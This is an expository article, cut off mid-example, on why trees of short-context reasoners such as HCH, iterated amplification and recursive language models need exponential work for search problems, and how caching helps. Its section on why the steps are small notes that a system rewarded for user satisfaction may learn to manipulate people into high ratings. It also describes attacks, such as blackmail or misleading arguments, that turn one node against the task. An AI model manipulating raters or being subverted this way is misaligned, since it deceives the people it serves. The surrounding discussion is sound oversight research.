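# The exponential cost of solving search problems with trees of short-context reasoners

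## Search problems, bounded reasoners and trees of questions

A search problem has answers that are quick to check but slow to find, such as the combination of a lock or a timetable without clashes. One way to attack such a problem is to divide the possible answers among many reasoners, people or AI models, each of whom has little time and reads only a little. If each reasoner can pass parts of its question to others, the group forms a tree, with the original question at the top and very small questions at the bottom. AI safety researchers began studying such trees in the second half of the 2010s, hoping to train powerful AI systems on the answers of a tree of careful humans, in which no step would be too big for a person to get right. The obstacle is that when nobody in the tree knows which answers are promising, the number of branches can double with each extra binary digit in the answer.

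### The example

A search problem has a checker F, a function that is quick to compute and returns 0 or 1. Given an instance t, the task is to find a string s of n binary digits such that F(s, t) = 1. Every string of n binary digits is a candidate. A shorter string such as 01 is a partial candidate, which stands for all the candidates that begin with it.

For example, suppose t consists of the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 15, with a target of 22. The digits of s mark which numbers to take, and F returns 1 if the marked numbers add up to 22. The candidate 0101 takes 7 and 15, so it passes, and the other fifteen candidates fail. Checking all sixteen by hand is easy. With 64 numbers there are about 18 billion billion candidates, although checking any one of them still takes at most 63 additions and a comparison. Showing that no candidate works is harder still, because no single check is enough to prove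 it.

Looking for a mathematical proof has the same form. The instance t is the statement to prove, s is the text of a candidate proof written in binary, and F is a program that checks the text line by line and returns 1 if every line follows from earlier ones and the last line is t. A proof twice as long takes only somewhat longer to check, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Mathematicians use their sense of which lines are worth trying instead of listing every text, but a reasoner who sees only a fragment of the problem may lack that sense.

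### Nodes and their limits

A node is one reasoner in the tree. It receives a question, may ask subquestions of other nodes (its children), and returns an answer to the node that asked (its parent). The context limit is the most a node can read and write while answering one question.

In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide thinking among many people, limits each node by time. A node is a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task, and a method for solving a larger task x is an algorithm that may call on H at most n times. The workers could form a chain, in which each one improves the notes left by the last, or a tree. To find 351 × 5019 with a tree, the worker at the top asks a separate worker for each smaller product, such as 300 × 5019, and then adds up the results.

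A 15-minute limit per worker needs a rule for whether the clock runs while a worker waits for child workers to finish. If it runs, the entire tree has only 15 minutes. If it stops, the worker can keep thinking while waiting, which defeats the limit. Ought preferred to stop the clock and give the next step to a fresh worker, who knows only what the previous one wrote down. To keep the tree finite, each node also has a budget of calls. It gives part of this budget to every child and gets back whatever the child does not use.

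The limit can be far tighter than 15 minutes. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, found two versions of the node in the writings of Paul Christiano, the researcher behind most of these ideas. In one, a human has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much of the input as the time allows. In the other, the human sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. That range corresponds to between 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, by Saunders's calculation, or between 26 and 99 binary digits. A node at the lower end could not read a long instance t, let alone keep track of what other branches had tried.

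### HCH

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's idealised version of the tree. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), he imagined a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered this as the best available way to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

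The recursion has to stop somewhere. If Hugh passes on every question he receives, the recursion never ends and nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, described a strategy that avoids this, in which Hugh answers what he can and splits anything too complicated into smaller questions. Faced with a conjecture, he might decide that three lemmas would be enough to prove it and ask for each separately. The copy who gets the first lemma may need further lemmas, but eventually some copy sees a proof directly. Christiano accepted that the definition needs the recursion to end in this way. Otherwise several sets of answers can satisfy it, some of them bad, and nothing in the definition identifies the good one.

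In plain HCH, a child sees only its question and answers once. Christiano later proposed a stronger version, strong HCH, in which the parent can send follow-up messages. In Ought's description, creating a child gives the parent a label for it, and each message returns a reply and a new label for the child as it is after that exchange. The parent can later write to any of these versions, or give a label to another node so that it can write too. People cannot be saved and restored like this, so in practice Ought gave each message to a different worker, along with the written record of the exchange so far. Follow-up messages matter a lot for search, because a parent told that a branch holds no solution can ask what went wrong there.

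### Passing on what nobody has read

A node that can read for 15 minutes cannot take in a list of a million entries, so it could not be asked to sort one without some extra mechanism. Ought dealt with this by using pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A node can ask a child to "add up the numbers in #1" without opening #1. It can also open the pointer and see a little of what is inside, which may include more pointers. For example, a worker can receive a book as its first few sentences plus a pointer to the rest.

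In the example above, a node can ask a child whether any string beginning with 01 passes the check for #1. The label #1 stands for the instance t, so the question doesn't have to include t itself. The nodes that carry out the check read t piece by piece and can divide the addition among themselves.

As Ought pointed out, a tree or chain of workers with pointers can carry out any computation, because each worker can perform one step of a universal Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) while looking only at the current spot on its tape. The context limit therefore does not restrict what a tree can compute in principle. The open questions are how many nodes the computation takes, and whether workers who each see so little could think of the right program to run.

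People's intuitions about what such trees can solve vary widely. The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano for the hardest problem HCH could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions of the next level, with ten levels in all. That is roughly 1.1 billion days of human work. Christiano guessed that such a tree, with pointers, could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was unsure, saying that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

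### Amplification, distillation and the loop between them

Nobody can run a tree of a billion people, so Christiano wanted to train a model to behave like such a tree. The standard account is *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018).

Amplification lets a reasoner answer harder questions by consulting many copies of itself or of an assistant. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a human expert H works with copies of the current model X. H reads a question Q and writes a subquestion, X answers it, H writes another, and after a fixed number of these exchanges H gives a final answer. They write Amplify^H(X) for H and the copies working together. This collaboration can be very inefficient: if ten copies together do only 10% better than one alone, X can still learn from the combined system.

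Distillation then trains a fast model, X, to reproduce the slow system's answers. X learns from pairs of questions and final answers from the amplified system, so it does not have to follow the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues discarded the decomposition after training and expected that X might solve the task quite differently, with heuristics that consider the problem as a whole. (A heuristic is a fallible rule of thumb; in a search, it is a judgement about which branches are worth exploring.) To save the expert's time, they also trained a second model to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and used it in place of H to produce the pairs.

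Iterated amplification alternates the two, so that the newly trained model becomes the assistant in the next round. In one task from the 2018 experiments, the context is a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after k shuffles. H can look up the effect of one shuffle, and so can work out two or three without help. Once X has learned to answer those, H can find where the item is after four shuffles by asking X where it is after two, then asking again starting from there. X then learns to answer for four shuffles, which lets H work out eight. In the actual experiments, a hand-written program played H, and the steps ran in parallel instead of in separate rounds. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, although H splits a question only once at each stage of training.

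### Why the steps are small

Christiano and Amodei, announcing amplification for OpenAI, said it was meant to train AI systems, under indirect human supervision, on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly. The usual alternative is to reward a system for some measurable stand-in for the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system that pursues user satisfaction hard enough may learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings. Amplification uses no such score. The goal is implicit in which subquestions the human asks and how the human weighs the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, someone has to decide how to weigh disruption during construction against costs decades later. In the tree, a person decides this as a separate question, with the relevant estimates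 at hand, and can oversee a step of that size but not the whole comparison.

Security is a second reason to keep inputs very small. Saunders described the worry as an "attack" on a node, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat that turns one copy against the task. A corrupted copy can pass the same text to others, and the more copies a tree uses, the more likely it is that at least one is corrupted. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, designers can hope to verify that none of them has this effect.

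That safety makes the tree less capable. Saunders observed that a node that can only ever see a finite set of inputs could be replaced by a lookup table listing its response to each, so anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should doubt that this kind of tree could. People also have a great deal of knowledge that they can use only when they see a whole task, and much of that knowledge is lost when it is split into pieces. Saunders thought that a tree might recover the lost performance in other ways, including by searching through possible solutions.

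In this scheme for overseeing AI, the obvious way to divide a search is by the digits of the answer. A node looking for s can give one child the strings that begin with 0 and another the strings that begin with 1, and each child can do the same with the next digit. Christiano and colleagues used the same division in another of their tasks, which asks for the total of a function over all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*. H fills in the first star with 0 and asks for the total, fills it in with 1 and asks again, and adds the two. The researchers warned that running such a decomposition directly, all the way down, was not efficient for any of their tasks. If the nodes have to try candidates branch by branch like this, what keeps the tree from growing exponentially, and which node knows enough to prune it by telling the others which branches to skip?

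## How a tree searches by branching, and what it costs

When no node knows which branches to skip, the tree has to follow all of them. Each node receives a partial candidate and has to find out whether any solution begins with it. With the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 15 and a target of 22, the root asks one child "Is there a solution starting with 0?" and another "Is there a solution starting with 1?" Each child adds a digit and asks two children of its own, until a node receives all four digits. That node is a leaf, and it runs the checker. The leaf for 0101 returns it as a solution, while the other leaves return "none". Every node above the leaves returns a solution if either child found one, so 0101 passes up through the nodes for 010, 01 and 0 to the root.

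No node in this tree needs to understand the problem. A node above the leaves only adds a digit to a string and compares two replies, which are small, safe steps. But its question gets longer with each level. Christiano considered two input limits, one of up to 99 binary digits and one of about 26. A partial candidate of 60 digits fits within the larger limit but not the smaller, so a node under the smaller limit would need a pointer to the string. A leaf that cannot read the whole instance can split the addition among children. With 64 numbers, this adds about a hundred nodes under each leaf, and that number grows only in proportion to n.

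### Counting the nodes

The tree has one node at the top, two below it, then four, and so on down to 2ⁿ leaves. The total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1.

The tree has 31 nodes for four numbers, about 2 million for twenty, and about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ for sixty. Just over half of the nodes are leaves, so the tree does only about twice as much work as a single reasoner checking every candidate in turn. The work is large almost entirely because there are so many candidates.

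All the nodes on one level can work at once, so with unlimited workers the elapsed time of a search is n steps down and n steps back up. If each step takes 15 minutes, a 60-digit search finishes in 30 hours. Working in parallel doesn't reduce the total work, though. Eight billion people doing 15-minute tasks around the clock would need more than 8,000 years to finish it.

A node could save some work by asking about 0 first, and about 1 only if the first child finds nothing. If there is exactly one solution, in a random place, this halves the work on average. If there is no solution, it saves nothing. In both cases, the search loses the speed of working in parallel.

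More generally, if each node has b children and the tree is d levels deep below the root, there are bᵈ leaves. Changing the tree's shape does not reduce the number of leaves a search needs. If each node fixes ten digits at a time, it has 1,024 children and a 60-digit search takes only six levels, but 1,024⁶ equals 2⁶⁰. The tree that cousin_it described, in which everyone has a day, has a billion leaves, enough to try every string of 29 binary digits if each leaf checks one candidate. If each leaf checks a thousand, the tree can search 39 digits, and each doubling of the workforce adds one more.

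The number of levels depends on the length of the answer, which the problem fixes. A node could follow fewer branches if it had a heuristic good enough to skip some.

### What an unlimited tree could solve

Such trees are extremely powerful if we ignore how many nodes they use. Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the resources they need grow with the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does any selection of these numbers add up to 22?" is in NP, because the selection itself is the proof. PSPACE allows any amount of time but only a polynomial amount of memory. EXP allows exponential time and includes some very hard problems, such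 as deciding whether a player can force a win at Go on boards of any size. Each class contains the ones before it.

The digit tree tries every possible proof, so plain HCH can already solve every problem in NP. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger showed that HCH can go further. Hubinger replaced the human H with a program that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, and let H consult a trained model M. A training scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which a perfectly trained M always gives the right answer. Hubinger pointed out that H may still be unable to verify that answer.

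The proof for PSPACE uses M to run a Turing machine. Each question contains the machine's full configuration: its internal state, the symbol under its reading head, and the tape to the left and right. H works out one step. If the machine has stopped, H returns its result. Otherwise H asks M about the new configuration and returns M's answer. A machine that uses only polynomial memory has a tape short enough to write into a question, so plain HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE.

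A machine that runs for exponential time may fill a tape that is too long to fit in any question. Hubinger solved this problem for a different training scheme in the same post, and soon afterwards showed that the solution also works for plain HCH. H asks smaller questions, such as "What state was the machine in after step i?" and "Which symbol was j cells from the head after step i?" Even if i is exponentially large, its digits fit in a question. Each answer follows from two or three answers about step i − 1, and so on back to step 0, which H can answer directly. Plain HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP. Pointers remove the limit on the tape, so strong HCH can solve every problem that any program can settle in finite time.

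None of these proofs counts the total work. In the PSPACE proof each node has one child, so the tree is a single chain, which can be exponentially long. In the EXP proof each node has at least two children, which answer questions about the previous step of the computation being simulated. Unless the tree stores its answers, the number of nodes at least doubles with each step, so simulating only 60 steps would take about as many nodes as the 60-digit search.

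The proofs also assume a model that has reached the best possible score in training, however much computing power that takes. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that nobody can build such a model, because no machine can solve problems outside P in practice, yet the existing arguments that these schemes are safe are about that model. Hubinger agreed that the arguments do not automatically carry over to real models, but he did not think this necessarily counted against the schemes. He thought it meant that researchers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

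Another commenter doubted that "polynomial time" is a good description of a person. A person can solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, though the general problem is among the hardest in NP, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how the computation needed grows with the size of the problem, while people have fixed limits. Hubinger regarded the results as something like analogies, useful for comparing how powerful different schemes are in theory. That seems right, since the results don't settle how much computation the schemes would need.

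### Recursion in language models

Hubinger's nodes are idealised programs. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved similar results for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and trained small models to work this way. Their design gives one language model two operations, "call" and "return". With "call", the model writes a subquestion, and a fresh copy receives only that subquestion as its prompt while the parent waits. With "return", the copy gives its answer, and the system deletes the copy's reasoning, adds only the answer to the parent's text, and lets the parent continue. A copy can make its own calls, so at any moment there is a stack of paused contexts with one active context on top.

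There are two measures of memory. Local space is the length of the longest single context, and global space is the total length of all the contexts on the stack. Paused contexts can be kept in ordinary storage, so the model's attention window limits only local space. In the digit search, the system would go down one branch at a time, holding the nodes for 0, 01 and 010 on the stack while it checks 0101.

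Their main theorem is that, up to a constant factor in S, a recursive model with a local space of S tokens can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time exponential in S. The theorem assumes that S is at least the length of the input. In the proof, each context holds the input plus a few tokens that identify a time step and a tape position, much like Hubinger's questions. A model without recursion has to fit its whole chain of reasoning into one context, so it would need an exponentially longer context to solve the same problems.

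Yang and colleagues give two caveats to the theorem. Recursion does not shorten the input, so a call that has to read a long document still needs a context long enough to hold it. The construction may also need exponentially deep recursion, with repeated calls that increase the total number of tokens. Storing and reusing answers can reduce the repetition, but the basic model does not do this.

If the recursion depth stays fixed as problems grow, a recursive model is only guaranteed to solve problems whose working memory fits into one context. A single model can do as much by periodically summarising its notes and deleting the originals, and Yang and colleagues proved that no method that keeps to a single sequence can do better. However, shallow recursion uses a total number of tokens that is only proportional to the running time of the computation it imitates.

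Exhaustive search needs very little memory, because a single model could write down a candidate, check it, and replace it with the next until it had tried them all. Such a search therefore fits into a short context without a deep tree. A deep tree does let many nodes work at once, unlike the one-at-a-time version of Yang and colleagues.

They also proved that adding tools, other models or a more elaborate controller does not let a system solve a larger class of problems if each call still has the same local space and the tools are not too powerful. One explanation is that a node holding at most L symbols can receive only a number of different questions exponential in L, and a computer could work out a table of all the answers in time exponential in L. This is the lookup table Saunders had in mind for nodes with a small set of inputs. Pointers avoid this limit because the same label can stand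 for different data on different occasions.

### Two experiments

The first task was SAT, in which the solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses. Yang and colleagues took logic puzzles written in everyday language from an existing benchmark and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to solve them by backtracking. Each call sets one more variable and simplifies the clauses. If the result contains a contradiction, the call returns "No" and the parent tries the opposite value.

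The training puzzles had at most 30 clauses and 15 variables. The researchers tested the model on 100 new puzzles at each of three levels. It got 98% right on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, which had 31 to 50 clauses. Guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model given only a prompt, got 88%, 64.8% and 51.4%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of recursion, because the small model had practised on this type of puzzle and the large models had not. The experiment did not include a small model trained on the same puzzles without recursion. On hard puzzles, the margin over guessing is also modest for a sample of 100. Every call could see the original puzzle in full, so the experiment does not show how well nodes do when each sees only a fragment.

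The second task, Go on a 4×4 board, gives a cleaner comparison. An exact solver worked out which player could force a win from each position and recorded the search that proved it. Yang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch, each with 3.18 million parameters, to reproduce these searches in three formats. The first model wrote a single continuous transcript. The second used a method named PENCIL, which let it erase finished reasoning from its transcript. The third used call and return, evaluating each child board in a new context that passed back only "Win" or "Lose". All three models had the same amount of training.

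| Format | Whole search correct, usual lengths | Whole search correct, longer searches | Right answer with a valid search | Longest active context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous transcript | 73.4% | 1.0% | 81.6% | 16,356 tokens |
| Transcript with erasing | 71.0% | 5.6% | 90.6% | 595 tokens |
| Call and return | 91.8% | 38.5% | 96.9% | 54 tokens |

For the column on longer searches, the models were trained only on shorter ones. All three formats gave the right final answer at least 96% of the time on positions like those in training. Because a model can guess a yes-or-no label without a proper search, the fourth column shows how often the answer was right and the search was also correct at every move.

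The recursive format clearly helps a model carry out a long search with a small active context, but it does not shorten the search. In both experiments, total tokens rose steeply with problem size while the active context stayed small. The Go models learned to copy an exact solver, so the experiment tested whether they could follow a search reliably, not whether they could tell which moves were worth looking at.

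Deep trees also have a reliability problem. Yang and colleagues noted that mistakes in subtasks can spread upwards, though the mistaken reasoning disappears when a child returns. In the digit search, a parent can run the checker on any solution a child reports, so a false alarm does little harm. The serious mistake is for a node to report "none" when there is a solution below it. If every node on the path makes that mistake one time in a hundred, independently of the others, a single solution 60 digits deep gets back to the root only a little over half the time.

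### When the checker gives no clues

Some of the work would be necessary even without trees or short contexts. Suppose the checker F is a black box, so a searcher can learn about it only by submitting strings and seeing whether it returns 0 or 1. Then no method is guaranteed to settle whether a solution exists in fewer than 2ⁿ checks.

To see why, imagine an opponent who chooses F as the search goes along and returns 0 every time. After 2ⁿ − 1 checks, one string remains. The answers so far fit both a checker that rejects everything and a checker that accepts only the last string. Whether a searcher who stops now says "no solution" or "there is a solution", the answer is wrong for one of these checkers, so the searcher has to check the last string to tell them apart.

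Choosing strings at random does not help much. If there is one solution in a random place, k different checks find it with probability k/2ⁿ, so an even chance takes half of all the candidates. A machine that makes a trillion checks a second would get through every 60-digit string in 13 days. For 100 digits it would need about 40 billion years. (A quantum computer could manage with roughly the square root of the number of checks, which is still exponential.)

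This argument doesn't depend on memory, so it applies equally to a billion short-context workers and to one brilliant searcher who remembers every failed attempt. The digit tree makes exactly 2ⁿ checks, which is the best any ordinary searcher can do on a black box in the worst case. The tree also has roughly as many nodes that only pass messages. No heuristic can improve on this worst case, because a failed check gives no information about any other string.

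### When the checker can be read

Real checkers are programs that a searcher can read. The checker in the running example adds up numbers, and a searcher who knows that can rule out many selections without trying them. The P versus NP question is whether reading the checker always helps enough for a computer to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

That question is still open, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026. He gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. Fortnow believes that P and NP are different, because an efficient algorithm would have to find a solution in a mostly unstructured set of possibilities, but he does not expect people or AI to prove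 it within a lifetime. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that other problems that looked hopeless have been solved.

A closely related question was settled in November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for formulas built from addition and multiplication. Theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

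An answer to P versus NP would not settle how much computation a search takes in practice. As Fortnow pointed out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and if P and NP differ, existing software might still do well on the cases people care about.

### The exponential time hypothesis

For many years, researchers who wanted to say more than "probably not polynomial" relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three entries. Every problem in NP can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem with only polynomial growth in size. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Better algorithms might lower the base of the exponential from 2 to 1.3 or 1.1, but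 they could not bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. An internal Claude model found a counterexample on 16 October 2026 without human input, as described in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's model independently found another, which OpenAI announced on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Both companies produced computer-checkable versions of their proofs. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than finding one. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

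Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which contradicts the hypothesis, but it does so extremely slowly. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still three quarters of n when n is 2⁶⁴.

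The actual algorithm does worse than that on any real problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own settings that even the faster version tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in any computer's memory. The discovery therefore doesn't yet help a tree solve an actual 3-SAT problem, but it removes the main reason for saying that 3-SAT can never be solved in less than exponential time.

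The result does not carry over to every search problem. Rewriting a problem as 3-SAT usually adds so many variables that the saving disappears. Fortnow noted that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) still take about 2ⁿ steps, and those for Subset Sum (the usual name for the running example) still take about 2^(n/2).

### A faster method that the plain tree cannot use

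The 2^(n/2) method for Subset Sum splits the numbers into two halves and lists every sum each half can make. If the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 15 and the target is 22, the first half gives 0, 4, 7 and 11, and the second gives 0, 9, 15 and 24. The method then looks for one sum from each list that add up to 22, and finds 7 and 15. If both lists are sorted, this search takes little more time than writing them down. Here the method computes eight sums instead of checking sixteen candidates. With 64 numbers, an ordinary computer can handle the two lists of about 4.3 billion sums, which replace 18 billion billion candidates.

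This works only if the first list is still available while someone goes through the second. In plain HCH, a child gets only its question, and no node can hold 4.3 billion numbers. The tree can follow the same idea by asking a separate child, for each sum from the second half, whether the first half can make up the difference. But each child has to search the first half from the beginning, so the tree does 4.3 billion searches of 4.3 billion selections each, which is 2⁶⁴ selections again. The short context adds work here, because a reasoner with a large enough memory would search the first half only once.

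## Sharing results between branches

When the tree splits 64 Subset Sum numbers into two halves, it has to search the first half again for every sum from the second, because nodes can't share results. If all the nodes could read and write one shared table, about 4.3 billion of them would each record one sum from the first half, and another 4.3 billion would each compute one sum from the second half and look up the target minus that sum. The tree would compute about 8.6 billion sums instead of 2⁶⁴, without guessing which branches look promising. The reduction is far larger in some other problems.

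### A route through 1,000 places

Suppose a single searcher has a map of 1,000 places with one-way links between some of them, and wants to know whether any route leads from place A to place B. The searcher can keep a list of the places reached so far, starting with the links that leave A, adding any new places to the list, and doing the same for each place on the list. The searcher needs to read each link only once, so the search takes at most 999,000 readings.

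A node with a short context may not have room for a list of 1,000 places. Trying the possible routes one by one is impractical, because a route through 1,000 places takes about 10,000 binary digits to write down, so the digit tree would have about 2^10,000 leaves. Walter Savitch's method divides the problem much better. A route from A to B never needs to visit the same place twice, so the search can be limited to routes of at most 1,024 steps. The top node considers each of the 1,000 places as a possible midpoint M. It asks one child whether a route of at most 512 steps leads from A to M, and another whether one leads from M to B. Each child splits its own question in the same way. After ten halvings, each question is whether one place can be reached from another in a single step, which a node can answer by looking for one link.

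Each of these questions contains two places and a step limit, which take about 24 bits. That fits even the smaller of Christiano's two limits, although a node also has to keep track of which midpoint it is trying. But each node has 2,000 children and there are ten levels below the root, so if every node asks all its subquestions, the tree has 2,000¹⁰, or about 10³³, leaf questions.

Almost all of this work is repetition. There are only a million ordered pairs of places, so the tree checks each pair for a link 10²⁷ times on average. Across all eleven step limits, from 1,024 down to 1, there are at most 11 million different questions. If the nodes store each answer the first time they work it out, at most 10 million questions need splitting, and each of those requires reading 2,000 stored answers. The total is about 20 billion readings, which is 20,000 times as many as the searcher with the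 list needs, but easy for a computer.

The tree does more work, but it can finish sooner. If the nodes fill in the table for routes of one step, then two, then four, they finish in about ten rounds, while the searcher with the list may have to follow a route for 999 steps, one after another.

### What a cache can reuse

Programmers call this kind of storage caching. Ought proposed it for trees of human workers. The system would save every worker's response and reuse it instead of handing out another task with the same input. Pointers allow much more reuse. If a worker decided what to do without opening a pointer, the decision cannot have depended on the pointer's contents, so the system can reuse the decision when the contents are different. In Ought's example, which computes the length of a list, one worker's decision about how to split a list can be reused for every other list. In the route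 example, a worker who sees "Is there a route from #1 to #2 of at most 1,024 steps?" would split the question the same way for all million pairs.

This reduces the number of decisions humans have to make, which was Ought's goal. On its own it does not shrink the tree, because a computer replaying the stored decisions would still have to go through all 10³³ leaf questions. To avoid that, the table has to hold finished answers, such as "there is no route from place 17 to place 402 of at most 64 steps".

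A finished answer can be reused only if the same question comes up again. In the digit tree it never does, because every node asks whether there is a solution starting with a different prefix, such as 01 or 10. To share answers, nodes have to leave out of their questions whatever no longer matters. In Subset Sum, a node needs to know how much of the target is left, but not which numbers its ancestors took. If the target is 22 and the list begins with 4, 7 and 11, taking only the first two numbers and taking only the third both leave 11, so both branches ask the same question about the remaining numbers.

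With 64 whole numbers of at most 1,000 each, the target can be at most 64,000. There are only about 4 million different questions (64 positions in the list times 64,000 possible remainders), and a tree with a cache could answer them all quickly. If the numbers have 20 digits each, two branches will rarely leave the same remainder, and the cache saves almost no work.

A cache also repeats mistakes. If a node wrongly reports that there is no route between two places, every parent that looks it up gets the same wrong answer, whereas separate nodes might have disagreed and revealed the error. The fast model that distillation produces is a kind of lossy cache, since it can get questions it has already seen wrong, though it can also answer new ones.

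### Many short attempts against one long one

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the workers share nothing until the end. Language models get a map made of two separate, identical pieces, written as a list of links in random order between randomly numbered points. The model has to say which of two points, t₁ or t₂, is connected to a third point, s. Exactly one of them is, so guessing gets 50%. A model can either write one long chain of thought before it answers or write many short chains independently. With short chains, a program then takes a majority vote or picks a chain that contains a valid exploration from s to t₁ or t₂.

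Their first theorem compares one long chain with many short ones. A transformer that writes a chain of polynomial length can solve every such problem, because it has room to carry out the list-keeping search. If the chains have a fixed length, a majority vote over polynomially many of them does hardly better than guessing on some maps. The second half of the theorem assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything a computer with very little memory can. Such a circuit can compute a fixed-length chain, and also a majority vote over many of them.

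For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues used the vertex query model, a simplified picture in which a searcher can learn about the map only by naming a point and getting back its neighbours. The length of a chain of thought limits the number of these queries. In the second theorem, the map consists of two separate lines of L points. A searcher can walk from s to the end of its line with L − 1 queries. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, the searcher is right exactly half the time, because there is some stretch of the map where it has queried neither line, and its results don't rule out the two lines crossing there.

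The third theorem covers searchers who can make more queries than the shortest route requires. The map is a series of d junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one of l steps and one of 2l steps, and the searcher can ask only about points it has already come across. The shortest route takes l × d steps, but the searcher cannot tell the short path from the long one without following one of them for l steps, so it needs at least 1.5 × l × d queries on average. Slightly more than 2 × l × d queries almost always succeed if d is large. If the query limit is a fixed fraction below 1.5 × l × d, the searcher's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d. A majority vote then needs exponentially many searchers to be right even two times in three.

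The experiments used similar maps that also had dead ends. The researchers trained small transformers to write either the shortest route, a route without its dead ends, or a full depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and then backs up. All three models were trained on the same number of tokens. On maps with a depth of five, the model trained on full searches always produced a valid exploration. The model trained on routes without dead ends did so 11.16% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes 0.0%.

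The short-answer models could not look ahead, so they chose paths more or less at random. On a map of depth d, a random depth-first search finds the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)), which is 1 in 768 at depth five. Getting the right answer 95% of the time would take almost 1,800 attempts, even with a program that recognises a valid route, and each extra level would multiply the number of attempts by four.

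Three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each showed the same pattern on a smaller map. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, and combining up to 64 attempts did not make up for chains that were too short. In another experiment, Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly retrained the route-writing model on its own successful answers. On maps of depth three, its rate of valid explorations rose from 21.16% to 92.02% after four rounds. Its chains also got longer, as it learned to back out of dead ends that its original training data had left out.

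They acknowledge that the vertex query model fits their experiments but has no direct theoretical backing, and that for other problems the best method may be a mixture of long chains and many attempts.

The theorems also apply only to independent attempts. In a tree, a parent reads its children's answers and can use them in its next question. On the map of two lines, a node that receives a point and the one before it can look up the next point, then pass the current and next points to a child. L − 1 nodes can therefore follow the entire line with one query each. The tree as a whole still has to make enough queries to solve the problem, but no single context has to hold more than a few points.

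### Learning from a failed branch

The list of visited places keeps the searcher from exploring the same area twice. SAT solvers similarly record failures to avoid repeating them. Each clause in a SAT problem is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold.

The classic method, DPLL, dates from the early 1960s and is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It sets one variable at a time and works out the consequences. Whenever all the conditions in a clause but one have failed, the last one has to hold. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back to its most recent choice and tries the other value. The search follows the digit tree, except that each branch ends as soon as a contradiction appears. The recursive model that Yang and colleagues trained on logic puzzles searches in much the same way.

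DPLL forgets why a branch failed. Ginsberg (2015), in *Satisfiability and Systematicity*, gives a small example with six variables and four clauses:

1. If a is true, b is true.
2. If b and e are true, c is true.
3. If a and e are true, d is true.
4. c, d and f are not all true.

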